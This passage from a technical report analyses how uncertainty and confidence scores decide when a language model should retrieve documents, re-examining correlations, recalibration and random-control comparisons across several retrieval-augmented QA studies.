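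DRAGIN's 66.6% is equally uninformative about self-knowledge. It ranks questions almost at random and always starts by searching, so its lead can't come from choosing the right questions. It also rewrites the query, searches twice on average and regenerates the answer, and those steps probably explain the 5.6 points it gains over a single search. Its self-knowledge score may still influence when the later searches happen, but an AUROC calculated once per question doesn't measure that.

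The gates built on plain scores do use their ranking. The five scores that the researchers examined most closely had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74. Gates using them searched on 22% to 30% of TriviaQA questions and got 64.0% to 65.0% of all questions right, while a gate that searched on a random 30% would be expected to get 62.8%. Claim-conditioned probability, which tries to remove uncertainty about wording, did best of the 27 scores, getting 66.2% right with searches on 28% of questions. It got two fewer questions right than DRAGIN but used about a third as many model calls.

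### A correlation of −0.02 and one of 0.65

Moskvoretskii and colleagues report two Spearman correlations between accuracy and AUROC, and either one alone would be misleading. A Spearman correlation compares rankings instead of values. It is 1 when two measures rank the methods identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

The first correlation, in an appendix, is −0.02. It comes from values normalised within each dataset, and the researchers use it to support a claim about adaptive retrieval methods in general, including pipelines. The same appendix table gives correlations of 0.63 and 0.75 between accuracy and two stricter measures of answer quality, and 0.79 between AUROC and another measure of self-knowledge. Measures of answer quality therefore correlate with one another, as do measures of self-knowledge, but the two groups are almost uncorrelated.

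The second is 0.65 and covers only the 27 uncertainty scores. For each dataset, the researchers ranked the scores by accuracy and by AUROC. They then averaged each score's two ranks separately over the six datasets and compared the averages. This leaves one point per score, and all the scores feed the same kind of gate.

The appendix doesn't list the methods used to calculate the −0.02, but the main tables give both an accuracy and an AUROC for twelve methods: seven pipelines (all except IRCoT, which has no score to evaluate) and five of the scores. Calculating the rank correlation over those twelve gives the following.

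| Dataset | Correlation of accuracy with AUROC |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.28 |
| SQuAD | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA | −0.33 |
| 2Wiki | −0.39 |
| HotpotQA | 0.44 |
| MuSiQue | −0.37 |

The six correlations average 0.03, close to the published figure, but three are clearly positive and three clearly negative. The negative ones have an obvious cause. On 2Wiki, for example, the pipelines rank highest for accuracy because they search several times, while the plain scores search once but mostly have better AUROCs. Single pipelines also have a large effect. Leaving out SeaKR raises the correlation on Natural Questions from 0.28 to 0.66.

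The correlation of 0.65 is therefore the better evidence of the two on whether a better score makes a better gate, because the comparison behind it comes closer to changing only the score. It supports the usual expectation that it does. If the 27 points were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.36 to 0.83, but several of the scores are variants of each other, so the true uncertainty is larger.

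It is still well short of 1. Two agreement-based scores, lexical similarity and EigValLaplacian, have the highest average ranks for accuracy. EigValLaplacian draws a graph of the similarities among sampled answers and measures how far it separates into clusters. Mean token entropy and SAR, a family of scores that give more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning, have the highest average ranks for AUROC. The researchers suggest, but don't test, that accuracy and AUROC respond differently to needless searches and missed ones. That fits the theory, since a gate uses one threshold and AUROC averages over all of them.

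### How much weight the accuracies can bear

Conclusions from either correlation depend on small differences in accuracy. Between the worst and best of the 27 scores, accuracy differs by 2.8 points on TriviaQA, 1.6 on both Natural Questions and 2Wiki, and less than a point on the other three, including MuSiQue, where the difference is 0.4 points, or two questions. The researchers resampled the questions (a bootstrap) and found a standard deviation of about two points for most of the accuracies, so on most datasets the whole range is within one standard deviation.

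That comparison is a little too harsh, because all the gates answered the same questions, so an unusually easy or hard sample affects them all. Suppose two gates get the same result on 480 questions, and of the other 20 one gets 14 right and the other 6, a gap of 1.6 points. If the gates were equally good, the standard deviation of the gap would be $\sqrt{20}/500$, or 0.9 points. A lead of 1.6 points would therefore be suggestive but not conclusive, and most of the leads among the 27 scores are smaller.

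The AUROCs are also noisy. By the usual approximation, an AUROC near 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.02 on TriviaQA and about 0.04 on MuSiQue, where the model gets only 53 questions right unaided. The five main scores lie within 0.03 of one another on TriviaQA and within 0.08 on MuSiQue. Noise in both measures tends to weaken a correlation, so the true correlation between the scores' AUROC and accuracy could be stronger than 0.65.

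On some datasets a gate also has little reason to do anything but search. The table of accuracies is enough to work out why. Let $r$ be the share of wrong unaided answers that retrieval repairs and $s$ the share of right ones that it spoils. If neither share varies with the score, skipping the search on a question is the better choice when $p\,s > (1-p)\,r$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{r}{r+s},$$

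where $p$ is the probability that the unaided answer is right. On SQuAD, retrieval repairs 92 of 412 wrong answers and spoils 24 of 88 right ones, so $r$ is 0.22, $s$ is 0.27, and a gate should skip only when $p$ exceeds 0.45. The model averages 17.6% on SQuAD, and few questions will reach 0.45. On TriviaQA the same calculation gives 0.58, against an average of 63.6%, so there the gate has real decisions to make.

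On SQuAD, 20 of the 27 scores produced a gate that searches on every question, or on so many that the average rounds to 1.00. Nineteen of these have exactly the same accuracy as the always-retrieve policy, 31.2%, and EigValLaplacian has 31.4%. Their AUROCs can therefore differ a great deal with almost no effect on accuracy. On 2Wiki, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, most of the gates also searched on more than 90% of the questions. All six datasets have some headroom, but the scores had little chance to use it except on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

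On MuSiQue, all 27 gates scored between 10.0% and 10.4%, below the 10.6% the model gets with no search. This is presumably because searching looked better on the training questions. At such low accuracies the order of the methods is close to random, yet MuSiQue counts for a sixth of the average rank.

The choice of classifier adds to the uncertainty. The study reports the best of five classifiers for each score, judged by downstream results, and mentions no separate validation set for that choice. Picking the best of five noisy results makes each gate look better than it is, and it favours scores whose results vary a lot between classifiers. EigValLaplacian has the best average accuracy rank (6.0) when each score gets its best classifier. Averaged over classifiers, its rank falls to 11.7, and average sequence probability, one of the simplest scores, ranks first. The combined score falls from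 11.3 to 25.7, nearly last. An accuracy ranking that changes this much with the classifier can't be expected to match an AUROC ranking, which doesn't involve a classifier.

Among the pipelines, extra searches do the most to obscure how self-knowledge affects results. On 2Wiki, IRCoT and Adaptive-RAG each get 45.4% and DRAGIN gets 45.6%, all about eight points better than a single search. Yet Adaptive-RAG has a self-knowledge AUROC of 0.71, DRAGIN has one of 0.46 (slightly worse than chance), and IRCoT has no self-knowledge score. Questions that need two facts benefit from two searches regardless of the gate's estimate. On SQuAD, where questions need one fact, IRCoT's repeated searches leave it more than four points behind a single search.

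Rowen's accuracy depends heavily on how the study counts a correct answer. On Natural Questions it gets 49.4% by the main measure, which only requires the reference answer to appear somewhere in the output, and 0.2% if the output must match the reference exactly, so its outputs are evidently long. The researchers prefer the main measure because it tolerates different wordings. That is reasonable for the 27 scores, where the two measures mostly agree, but it makes Rowen's accuracy hard to compare with anything else. Rowen's recorded overconfidence is also odd, because it equals that of a gate that never retrieves, although Rowen averages about seven searches per question.

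AUROC clearly doesn't predict accuracy across pipelines, because the pipelines differ in too many other ways. But the study gives no case in which a score with clearly lower AUROC beat one with higher AUROC by more than the noise when both were used in otherwise identical gates, with suitable thresholds, on questions where the gate had real choices.

### Moving a gate to a different set of questions

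Moskvoretskii and colleagues also trained the classifier for each score on one dataset and tested it on every other. Final accuracy usually fell by less than 4% of the gate's accuracy on its own dataset, and some gates improved. Self-knowledge, measured here as how often the gate correctly judged whether the model knew the answer, had large losses much more often and never improved. The number of searches changed most, mainly increasing.

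Final accuracy can hold up after transfer even if a gate's self-knowledge gets much worse, because the gate only chooses between two answers that are often both right or both wrong. Small accuracy losses are therefore weak evidence that good decisions don't require good self-knowledge. If a transferred gate stopped discriminating and searched on every question, the accuracy of lexical similarity on Natural Questions would drop from 51.2% to 49.6%, a relative loss of 3%, because always searching is nearly as good there as gating. The share of correct judgements would drop from 61% to 55%, a relative loss of 9%. On TriviaQA, accuracy would fall by about 6% and self-knowledge by about half, from 73% to 36%. The observed rise in searches is what one would expect if many gates drifted towards always searching.

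Averaged over the datasets, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the model's activations lie from those seen in training, gained 0.8% after transfer, more than any other score. Transfer could do it little harm because, even before transfer, its classifier chose to search on practically every question outside TriviaQA, whatever the score. On two datasets, its accuracy didn't change at all when the classifier came from another dataset. EigValLaplacian, which ranked first for accuracy on its home datasets, lost 2.8% on average, the most among the five main scores. Mean entropy, one of the best scores for AUROC, gained only 0.1%.

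The gains after transfer are mostly on MuSiQue, where some reach 8% to 10%. With a baseline of 10%, gains of that size amount to four or five questions.

Transfer tests are closer to what an operator faces, since users' questions rarely look like the development set. They give a mild reason to prefer a score with a high AUROC over one that only had the best accuracy in development. The evidence is thin, though, because it rests on a gap of about three percent between two scores, measured on 500 questions per dataset.

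### What later experiments add

The follow-ups of 2025 and 2026 test narrower questions, some of them on newer models. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) used the same model, datasets and baselines as the original study and shares several authors with it, so it is not an independent replication. It replaced the self-knowledge score with 27 features that require no call to the model when a question arrives, such as the type of question, the popularity of the people and places it names, and how often they occur in a text collection.

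On every dataset, at least one group of these features roughly matched the uncertainty scores. On TriviaQA, question type reached 64.0%, compared with 65.0% for maximum token entropy. On Natural Questions, popularity and frequency reached 49.8%, compared with 51.2% for EigValLaplacian. With 500 questions, gaps this small are compatible with either no difference or a real advantage for uncertainty. The feature gates needed one model call per question instead of up to two, but they searched more often. The popularity gate searched on 92% of Natural Questions.

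This also weakens the link between self-knowledge and decisions. If a gate that uses no information from the model performs about as well as one that does, then accuracy on these datasets is a poor way to tell good self-knowledge from bad. Marina and colleagues found that information from the model and information from outside it largely overlap. On simple questions, models tend to be more uncertain about more obscure subjects, so combining the two gave no consistent improvement.

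The ranking of the scores isn't settled either. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) tested gates that use only the first few tokens of a draft, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It sorted the questions into ten groups by uncertainty and checked unaided accuracy in each. When the score was the gap between the two most likely tokens or the disagreement among several predictions, accuracy fell steadily, or nearly so, as uncertainty rose. The trend was weaker for entropy, especially on Llama. In the 35-method comparison, however, mean entropy over the whole answer had one of the best AUROCs on the same Llama model. The two results don't contradict each other, because they cover different stretches of text, but entropy over the first few tokens and entropy over the whole answer should be judged as separate scores.

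The most direct answer to the weaknesses in the evaluation comes from Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, who built on the finding that simple scores suffice. They took one of the simplest, the average log-probability of the unaided answer's tokens, and tested it with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on about 2,000 questions per setting, four times as many as before. They selected every policy on development questions and scored it on others. And they compared each gate with the best simple policy that reads no more passages on average, where a simple policy is a fixed number of passages or a random mixture. (*Beyond Self-Knowledge*, another 2026 experiment, also matches its gate with a random one that makes the same number of searches.)

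With a budget of half a passage per question, the gate won in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. With a budget of one passage or more, it gained substantially only in some of the settings where passages came from a large Wikipedia index. Skipping retrieval had more to gain there because the passages spoiled more answers. When each question came with its own small pool of passages, five passages corrected 33.7% of Qwen3-8B's TriviaQA answers and spoiled only 3.7%. With the Wikipedia index, five passages corrected 14.7% and spoiled 13.2%, and the gate gained about five points, roughly a third of what an oracle could have gained.

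A stronger model doesn't necessarily make gating more valuable, even though it has more correct answers that retrieval could spoil. Qwen3-32B, the larger model, gets 68.2% of the TriviaQA questions right on its own and 61.6% with five Wikipedia passages, which fix 9.2% of its answers and spoil 15.8%. Never retrieving is therefore hard to beat, and the gate outperformed the best simple policy by only about one point at budgets of half a passage and of three passages.

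Dong and colleagues also timed the draft. It took nearly as long as answering with one passage, so the gate saves time only if it skips retrieval on most questions. At equal latency, the gains with the small pools disappeared. In the 35-method comparison, the plain scores skip most retrieval on TriviaQA, triggering it on fewer than a third of the questions. On SQuAD, 2Wiki, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, they trigger it on nearly all questions, so almost all the time spent drafting is wasted.

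## Recalibrating a retrieval agent while its answers are held fixed

Comparing whole systems can't isolate the effect of calibration, because systems with different scores usually also search and answer differently. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) changes only the number that the gate receives. Its agent answers multi-hop questions and may search up to three times. The experiment runs the gate on the same recorded answers twice, once with the model's stated confidence and once with that confidence recalibrated.

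### Recording the answers once and replaying them

Matched trajectory replay starts with a fixed evidence plan for each question. The plan alternates passages that the dataset marks as supporting the answer with distractors, which resemble the question but don't support its answer. It then assigns the passages in rotation to three slices. Each search reveals the next slice, and earlier slices stay visible.

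The model then answers the question four times, with no evidence (depth zero) and after one, two and three slices. Each time it returns a short answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, which the prompt defines as the probability that a judge would mark the answer correct. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compares each answer with the reference answers and marks it right or wrong.

In the replay, the gate starts at depth zero and uses only the confidence at the current depth. If the confidence is 0.7 or more, the gate commits, meaning it returns the recorded answer. Otherwise it searches, which uses one unit, and moves to the next depth. If the confidence is still below 0.7 after three searches, the gate returns no answer. It abstains if the confidence is 0.3 or less and marks the question for escalation otherwise. Nobody receives the escalated questions, and abstaining and escalating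 both count as zero.

If the stated confidences for a question are 0.80, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95 after zero, one, two and three searches, the gate returns the first answer without searching. If recalibration changes them to 0.40, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.75, the gate searches three times and returns the fourth answer. Both answers come from the same record, so only the change in scores can explain why the gate returned a different one.

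Chhikara tested three open models, Mistral Small 4, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, on 1,852 HotpotQA questions and 605 MuSiQue questions. He fitted one recalibration mapping per model on another 4,910 questions from the two datasets, using only the answers at depth zero.

### Isotonic regression on ten answers

The recalibration method is isotonic regression. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, describe it as finding values that never decrease as the score rises and are as close as possible, in squared distance, to the outcomes (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A simple procedure sorts the answers by score and starts with each outcome as its own value. Wherever a value is followed by a lower one, it replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until no value is lower than the one before it.

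Here are the results for the ten invented answers from the start of the report, now in ascending order.

| Score | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The right answer at 0.50 ranks below a wrong one at 0.60, so both get the value 0.50. The wrong answer at 0.85 ranks above two right ones, so all three get 0.67. Each value now equals the fraction of answers with that value that are right, so the calibration error on these ten answers is zero. The AUROC rises from 0.84 to 0.90 because some pairs that were in the wrong order are now tied. Berta and colleagues prove that isotonic regression never lowers the AUROC on the fitting data. It can lower the AUROC on new data, as it did in the worked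 example by merging types B and C.

With a threshold of 0.7, the gate commits to five of the original answers, four of them right. After recalibration it commits to two, both right. Accuracy among committed answers goes up from 80% to 100%, but overall accuracy, the share of all questions that end in a right answer, goes down from 40% to 20%. The two measures are linked by

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \text{committed accuracy} \times \text{coverage},$$

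and coverage has fallen from 50% to 20%.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If no further search is available, a threshold of 0.7 is right for an operator who gains 3 points from a right answer, loses 7 from a wrong one and gets 0 for no answer, because the gains and losses cancel at 70% accuracy. The original gate then earns 12 − 7 = 5 points and the recalibrated one earns 6. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves more generally that, on the fitting data, isotonic recalibration never does worse than the original scores when the gains and losses match the threshold.

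### The results at a threshold of 0.7

Each cell below gives the figure for stated confidence, then for recalibrated confidence. The last column gives the accuracy of a system that always searches three times and always answers.

| | Overall accuracy (%) | Committed accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) | Searches | Always three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | | |
| Mistral | 42.1 → 46.3 | 42.1 → 83.1 | 100.0 → 55.7 | 0.07 → 2.44 | 83.0 |
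| GPT-OSS | 70.7 → 78.7 | 70.9 → 89.0 | 99.6 → 88.5 | 0.44 → 1.43 | 89.3 |
| Qwen | 60.9 → 75.9 | 60.9 → 79.9 | 99.9 → 95.0 | 0.42 → 1.40 | 87.5 |
| **MuSiQue** | | | | | |
| Mistral | 15.9 → 3.3 | 15.9 → 45.5 | 99.7 → 7.3 | 0.26 → 2.92 | 54.9 |
| GPT-OSS | 45.6 → 28.9 | 49.9 → 80.3 | 91.4 → 36.0 | 1.16 → 2.59 | 61.7 |
| Qwen | 41.7 → 38.8 | 43.7 → 59.5 | 95.4 → 65.3 | 1.10 → 2.14 | 60.3 |

Committed accuracy rose in all six pairs, by 15.8 to 41.0 points. Coverage fell by between 4.9 and 92.4 points, and the gate added 0.98 to 2.66 searches per question. Overall accuracy rose by 4.2 to 15.0 points on HotpotQA and fell by 2.9 to 16.7 points on MuSiQue. Chhikara gives no confidence intervals. Most of the changes are too large to be noise, but Qwen's loss on MuSiQue could be, since it comes to about 17 questions out of 605.

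When the gate uses Mistral's stated confidence, it almost never searches, because the model is highly confident even without evidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA with this gate is only three points above the 39.1% that Mistral gets with no searches. Recalibration lowers the confidence enough to make the gate search.

Over both datasets together, the 70% confidence threshold works roughly as intended after recalibration. Committed answers are right 81.6% of the time for Mistral, 87.9% for GPT-OSS and 76.1% for Qwen, whereas with stated confidence all three fall below 70%. But on MuSiQue alone, Mistral and Qwen are well short of 70% even after recalibration. Three quarters of the questions used to fit the mapping came from HotpotQA, which is easier for these models, so the mapping probably assigns too much confidence on MuSiQue, even if it is well calibrated for the mixture.

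### Right answers that the gate withheld

The losses on MuSiQue depend on scoring unanswered questions as zero. The recalibrated gate leaves a question unanswered only after all three searches, so the record contains a final answer that it could have returned. Mistral's final answers are right on 54.9% of MuSiQue questions, but the gate answers only 7.3% of them, so it withholds a right answer on at least 47.6%.

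If both gates had to return their last answer instead of abstaining, the recalibrated one would reach at least 3.3 + 47.6 = 50.9% with Mistral on MuSiQue, and the original one at most 16.2%. The same calculation puts the recalibrated gate ahead in five of the six pairs, though only barely for GPT-OSS on MuSiQue. For the sixth, Qwen on MuSiQue, the bound is too loose to show which gate is better. The drop of up to 17 points is therefore no evidence that recalibration hurts a gate that must answer every question, as most of those in the 35-method comparison must.

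It isn't evidence that the recalibrated gate makes good choices either. With Mistral on MuSiQue, the gate makes 2.92 searches per question, almost the same as always searching three times. Averaged over the three models, revealing another slice corrected a wrong answer in 17.7% of cases and made a right one wrong in 3.6%. When retrieval is this reliable, always searching can work very well, and it gave the highest overall accuracy in every pair.

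Recalibration looks better for an operator who would rather give no answer than a wrong one. GPT-OSS on MuSiQue had the largest fall in overall accuracy. Per hundred questions, its original gate gave 45.6 right answers and 45.8 wrong ones, and the recalibrated gate gave 28.9 and 7.1. But at 3 points for a right answer and −7 for a wrong one, recalibration raises the total from −184 to +37. If searches carry no penalty, the recalibrated gate is better in all six pairs once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.43 times the reward for a right one. At 3 and −7 points, however, Mistral and Qwen on MuSiQue still have negative totals after recalibration, so an agent that never answered would do better.

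### Why the mapping fails after three searches

Isotonic regression, like other methods fitted on held-out data, assumes that later answers come from the same distribution as the fitting data, but answers written after a search do not. The table gives the ECE in percentage points at each depth, for stated and then recalibrated confidence, over both datasets.

| | Mistral | GPT-OSS | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
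| No search | 44.2 → 2.5 | 27.7 → 2.5 | 25.5 → 2.0 |
| One search | 27.4 → 18.1 | 12.2 → 9.5 | 22.0 → 5.5 |
| Two searches | 27.3 → 16.7 | 12.7 → 8.6 | 21.0 → 7.0 |
| Three searches | 15.4 → 23.0 | 6.1 → 8.0 | 12.8 → 14.6 |

Recalibration helps all three models up to two searches and hurts them at three. The mapping is already worse after the first search, when Mistral's recalibrated ECE rises from 2.5 to 18.1, but it is still better than no recalibration. For GPT-OSS, the recalibrated ECE doesn't rise between one search and three, and recalibration starts to hurt because the model's stated confidence becomes better calibrated.

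Stated confidence becomes better calibrated with more searches because the answers become more accurate. Mistral's confidence is high from the start, and its accuracy over both datasets rises from 32% with no search to 76% with three. At depth three, 2,293 of its 2,457 answers have a stated confidence of at least 0.9. Those answers have a mean stated confidence of 0.930 and are right 78.9% of the time, but the mapping lowers their mean confidence to 0.557. The mapping was fitted to answers given without evidence, so it applies the large discount that suited those answers to ones backed by all the evidence. GPT-OSS's answers with stated confidence of at least 0.9 have a mean of 0.930 and are right 93.4% of the time, so any discount makes their calibration worse, and the mapping lowers their mean to 0.884.

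The gate then treats many good answers as doubtful. Mistral's high-confidence answers at depth three meet a 70% accuracy requirement, yet their average recalibrated value is far below the threshold. This probably explains much of the lost coverage. A mapping fitted to depth-three answers would give that group about 0.79, and the gate would commit. On MuSiQue, though, the gate would then commit to many answers with an accuracy of about 55%, so knowing the depth isn't enough to fix the problem.

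The evidence plan may also explain why the reversal comes at the third search. Its list starts with a supporting passage, then a distractor, then the second supporting passage. Dealing that list into three slices puts the second supporting passage in the third slice, so when a question needs two passages, the agent can't have both before the last search. On HotpotQA, accuracy for all three models is slightly lower with two searches than with one, then rises by 12 to 17 points with the third. So the mapping may fail when the evidence becomes complete, which under another plan could happen after one search or five.

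Drift can also go the other way. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the stated confidence of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on HotpotQA questions that it got wrong in all three set-ups. Its confidence averaged 0.859 without search, 0.911 when the prompt let it search, and 0.967 after training to search. They suggest that confidence rises because a search engine nearly always returns some text, and the model takes the presence of text as support for its answer. With a code interpreter, whose error messages can reveal a mistake, confidence on wrong mathematics answers fell.

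A mapping fitted before any search would set confidence too high for answers like these, whereas it set confidence too low for Chhikara's. The difference may come from the evidence, since Chhikara's plan guarantees supporting passages and a real search engine doesn't. Xuan and colleagues measured only wrong answers, so their figures don't give the full calibration error. The direction can also depend on the model. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence over five turns of conversation fell for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and hardly changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while calibration error rose significantly for two of the three models tested.

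An agent whose evidence changes as it works therefore needs a score that accounts for that evidence. Chhikara suggests separate mappings for different depths or states, or regular refitting on newly labelled answers from later in the search. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) fits its mapping on states from inside search trajectories, with 32 sampled conclusions per state, but keeps the mapping fixed while training changes the model. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use features of the agent's whole trajectory, because methods built for single answers miss errors that accumulate across steps. Xuan and colleagues train the agent itself to state calibrated confidence.

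### The same threshold at two operating points

The mapping never reverses the order of the scores, so a higher threshold on the stated confidence can replace it, as in the worked example. A single threshold is enough here because the gate applies the same mapping at every depth. Raising that threshold could therefore produce every change in the results table.

Dong and colleagues tested whether recalibration changes a gate's decisions, using thresholds tuned on development questions. Recalibration cut Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA from 0.334 to 0.061, but the gates made the same decisions before and after in all 50 combinations of setting and score examined. Chhikara's results don't contradict this, because Chhikara deliberately kept the threshold at 0.7 to test whether that number keeps its practical meaning.

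The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which score makes the better gate. Determining that would require comparing the two at the same coverage or number of searches. Chhikara plots both gates at seven thresholds from 0.20 to 0.95, but describes the results as sampled points, not full curves. Full curves would coincide, apart from the effect of ties.

The published figures allow a rough comparison between the gate and a system that always answers and picks its number of searches at random, with the same average as the gate. With stated confidence, the gate has higher overall accuracy in five of the six pairs, by 0.8 to 7.4 points, which suggests that the ranking is informative. After recalibration, the gate has higher accuracy in only one pair, Qwen on HotpotQA, by about 1.5 points. The comparison puts the recalibrated gate at a disadvantage because it counts unanswered questions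 as wrong. But an operator who needs an answer to every question would have no reason to prefer the recalibrated gate in its current form.

The fixed evidence also limits the conclusions. Chhikara notes that in a live agent, a different action could change the next query and the passages it finds. This matters less for this gate, which can only stop or take the next step. If the agent never sees its own score, both versions follow the same path until one of them stops. The quality of the evidence is a bigger concern because every plan includes the supporting passages. A real search engine would probably correct fewer wrong answers and spoil more right ones, which would make the extra searches caused by recalibration less useful.

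## Whether low confidence predicts that retrieval will help

Unlike the searches in Chhikara's replay, a real search can return nothing useful, and then a low score is a poor reason to search. To measure how often low confidence coincides with a useful search, researchers must have the model answer each question with and without retrieval, then compare the difference with its earlier confidence. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) did this with three commercial models in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*.

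### Confidence and benefit on the same questions

The researchers tested three models, which the access service reported as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 500 test questions from each of the six datasets in the 35-method comparison. Each model answered each question under three policies, for a total of 27,000 runs.

One policy never retrieves, and another always adds up to five passages to the prompt. The third, the proposed drafting gate, searches when the model's stated confidence in its draft, from 0 to 1, is below a threshold. The threshold, tuned on development questions, is 0.9 for Claude and 1.0 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, so with those two the gate searches unless stated confidence is 1.0. The search engine ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It searches small collections of 6,299 to 17,687 passages built from the benchmarks'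 own texts.

Token-level F1 measures answer quality by word overlap with the reference answer. If the reference is "George Washington" and the model writes "President George Washington", two of the model's three words match and no reference word is missing, so the F1 is 0.8. The benefit of retrieval on a question is the F1 of the always-retrieve answer minus the F1 of the never-retrieve answer.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
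|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of confidence with final F1 | 0.276 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| ECE | 0.487 | 0.528 | 0.426 |
| Rank correlation of low confidence with benefit | 0.158 | 0.126 | 0.168 |
| AUROC for "retrieval improves F1" | 0.633 | 0.606 | 0.588 |

Low confidence is weakly associated with benefit from retrieval. Pooled across all models, the correlation is 0.154 (95% interval 0.131 to 0.177) and the AUROC is 0.628.

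The correlations of about 0.3 compare confidence with the gate's final answers, which makes them easy to misread as a measure of self-knowledge. GPT-5.5's gate searched on 98.5% of questions, so the model wrote nearly all of its final answers with passages in the prompt. For that model, the correlations mostly show that confidence before a search predicts answer quality after it. In Bouchard's formula this counts against a gate, because searches do little good on questions the model still gets wrong with help.

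All three models' stated confidence is much higher than their exact-match accuracy, and this gap accounts for almost all of their expected calibration error (ECE). GPT-5.5, for example, states an average confidence of 0.849 but matches the reference exactly on 36.4% of questions, a gap of 0.485. Some of the gap comes from correct answers worded differently from the reference, since an exact-match test rejects "President George Washington" when the reference is "George Washington". Recalibration could remove most of the error, but with a tuned threshold it would hardly change which questions the gate sends to the search engine.

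### The random control and the oracle

Sah and colleagues compared the gate with a random control. For each of the 18 dataset-model pairs, the control sends the same number of questions to the search engine as the gate, but picks them by a scrambled question number instead of by confidence. It uses the always-retrieve answer for those questions and the never-retrieve answer for the rest. Their oracle picks the better of the two answers for every question.

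| Policy | Mean F1 | Passages per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 4.97 |
| Random, same number of searches | 0.459 | 3.93 |
| Confidence gate | 0.483 | 3.95 |
| Oracle | 0.523 | 3.97 |

The gate beat the random control in 17 of the 18 pairs, by 0.024 on average. That looks like good evidence that confidence picks useful searches, but part of the lead can't come from picking. On 2Wiki, GPT-5.5's gate searched on all 500 questions, exactly like the always-retrieve policy, and still scored 0.666 against 0.651. On Natural Questions it skipped the search on only six questions. Even if retrieval had turned a perfect answer into a worthless one on all six, skipping them would have gained 0.012, yet the gate led always-retrieve by 0.034. This was one of only two leads over always-retrieve that stayed significant after correction for multiple tests.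 (A third significant difference went the other way.)

Chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation, since GPT-5.5's gate beat always-retrieve on all six datasets. The cause seems more likely to be some difference between the gate's two-call path and the fixed policies' single call. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that the control doesn't reproduce the two-call path.

Their threshold analysis gives a cleaner estimate because it recombines the answers of the two fixed policies according to confidence, so only the choice of questions affects the result. For Gemini, this gives an F1 of 0.500 with searches on 62.6% of questions. Random choice at the gate's search rates would be expected to reach 0.484, so choosing by confidence adds about 0.016, compared with the 0.025 that the gate as run gained over the same baseline. Always retrieving also averages 0.500 for Gemini, so choosing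 by confidence matched its F1 with over a third fewer searches, which is useful if searches are expensive. However, the extra draft call raised total token use across all three models to 28.2% above that of always retrieving.

The oracle is 0.056 above always-retrieve, and the gate as run gained 0.016 of that. The real headroom is probably smaller, because the oracle picks the better of two observed answers, and some of those are right by chance. If a model had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly with passages and an independent 50% chance without them, the oracle would be right 75% of the time even though retrieval made no difference.

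### How far perfect self-knowledge would get

An AUROC of 0.63 for predicting benefit looks poor next to the 0.7 or 0.8 that good scores reach for correctness. But even a perfect self-knowledge score wouldn't reach 1 on this target. Suppose a score is 1 whenever the unaided answer is right and 0 whenever it is wrong. Let $a$ be the share of questions the model gets right alone, $f$ the share that retrieval repairs and $b$ the share that stays wrong either way. Every repaired question has a score of 0. It ranks correctly against the questions in $a$ and ties with those in $b$, so

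$$\text{AUROC for benefit} = \frac{a + b/2}{a + b}.$$

The accuracies that Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B supply all three shares.

| | $a$ (%) | $f$ (%) | $b$ (%) | AUROC for benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 10.0 | 26.4 | 0.85 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 16.2 | 39.2 | 0.77 |
| 2Wiki | 31.8 | 18.2 | 50.0 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 17.4 | 54.0 | 0.67 |
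| SQuAD | 17.6 | 18.4 | 64.0 | 0.61 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 5.8 | 83.6 | 0.56 |

The average is 0.69. A graded score could do somewhat better if it ranked the errors that retrieval can fix below those it can't. The comparison with Sah and colleagues is rough, because they used stronger models and a different measure of quality. Still, it suggests that a score that perfectly separated wrong answers from right ones would close perhaps a sixth of the gap between 0.63 and 1, and that the rest depends on what the search will find.

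### A better-calibrated score that predicts less

Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, tested a much better-calibrated score on a related decision, whether to escalate from vector search to graph search. The system first answers from five passages found by vector search, which looks for text similar in meaning to the question. If it escalates, graph search follows links between people, places and works in a database extracted from the same kind of text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 1,800 questions from four of the datasets both ways.

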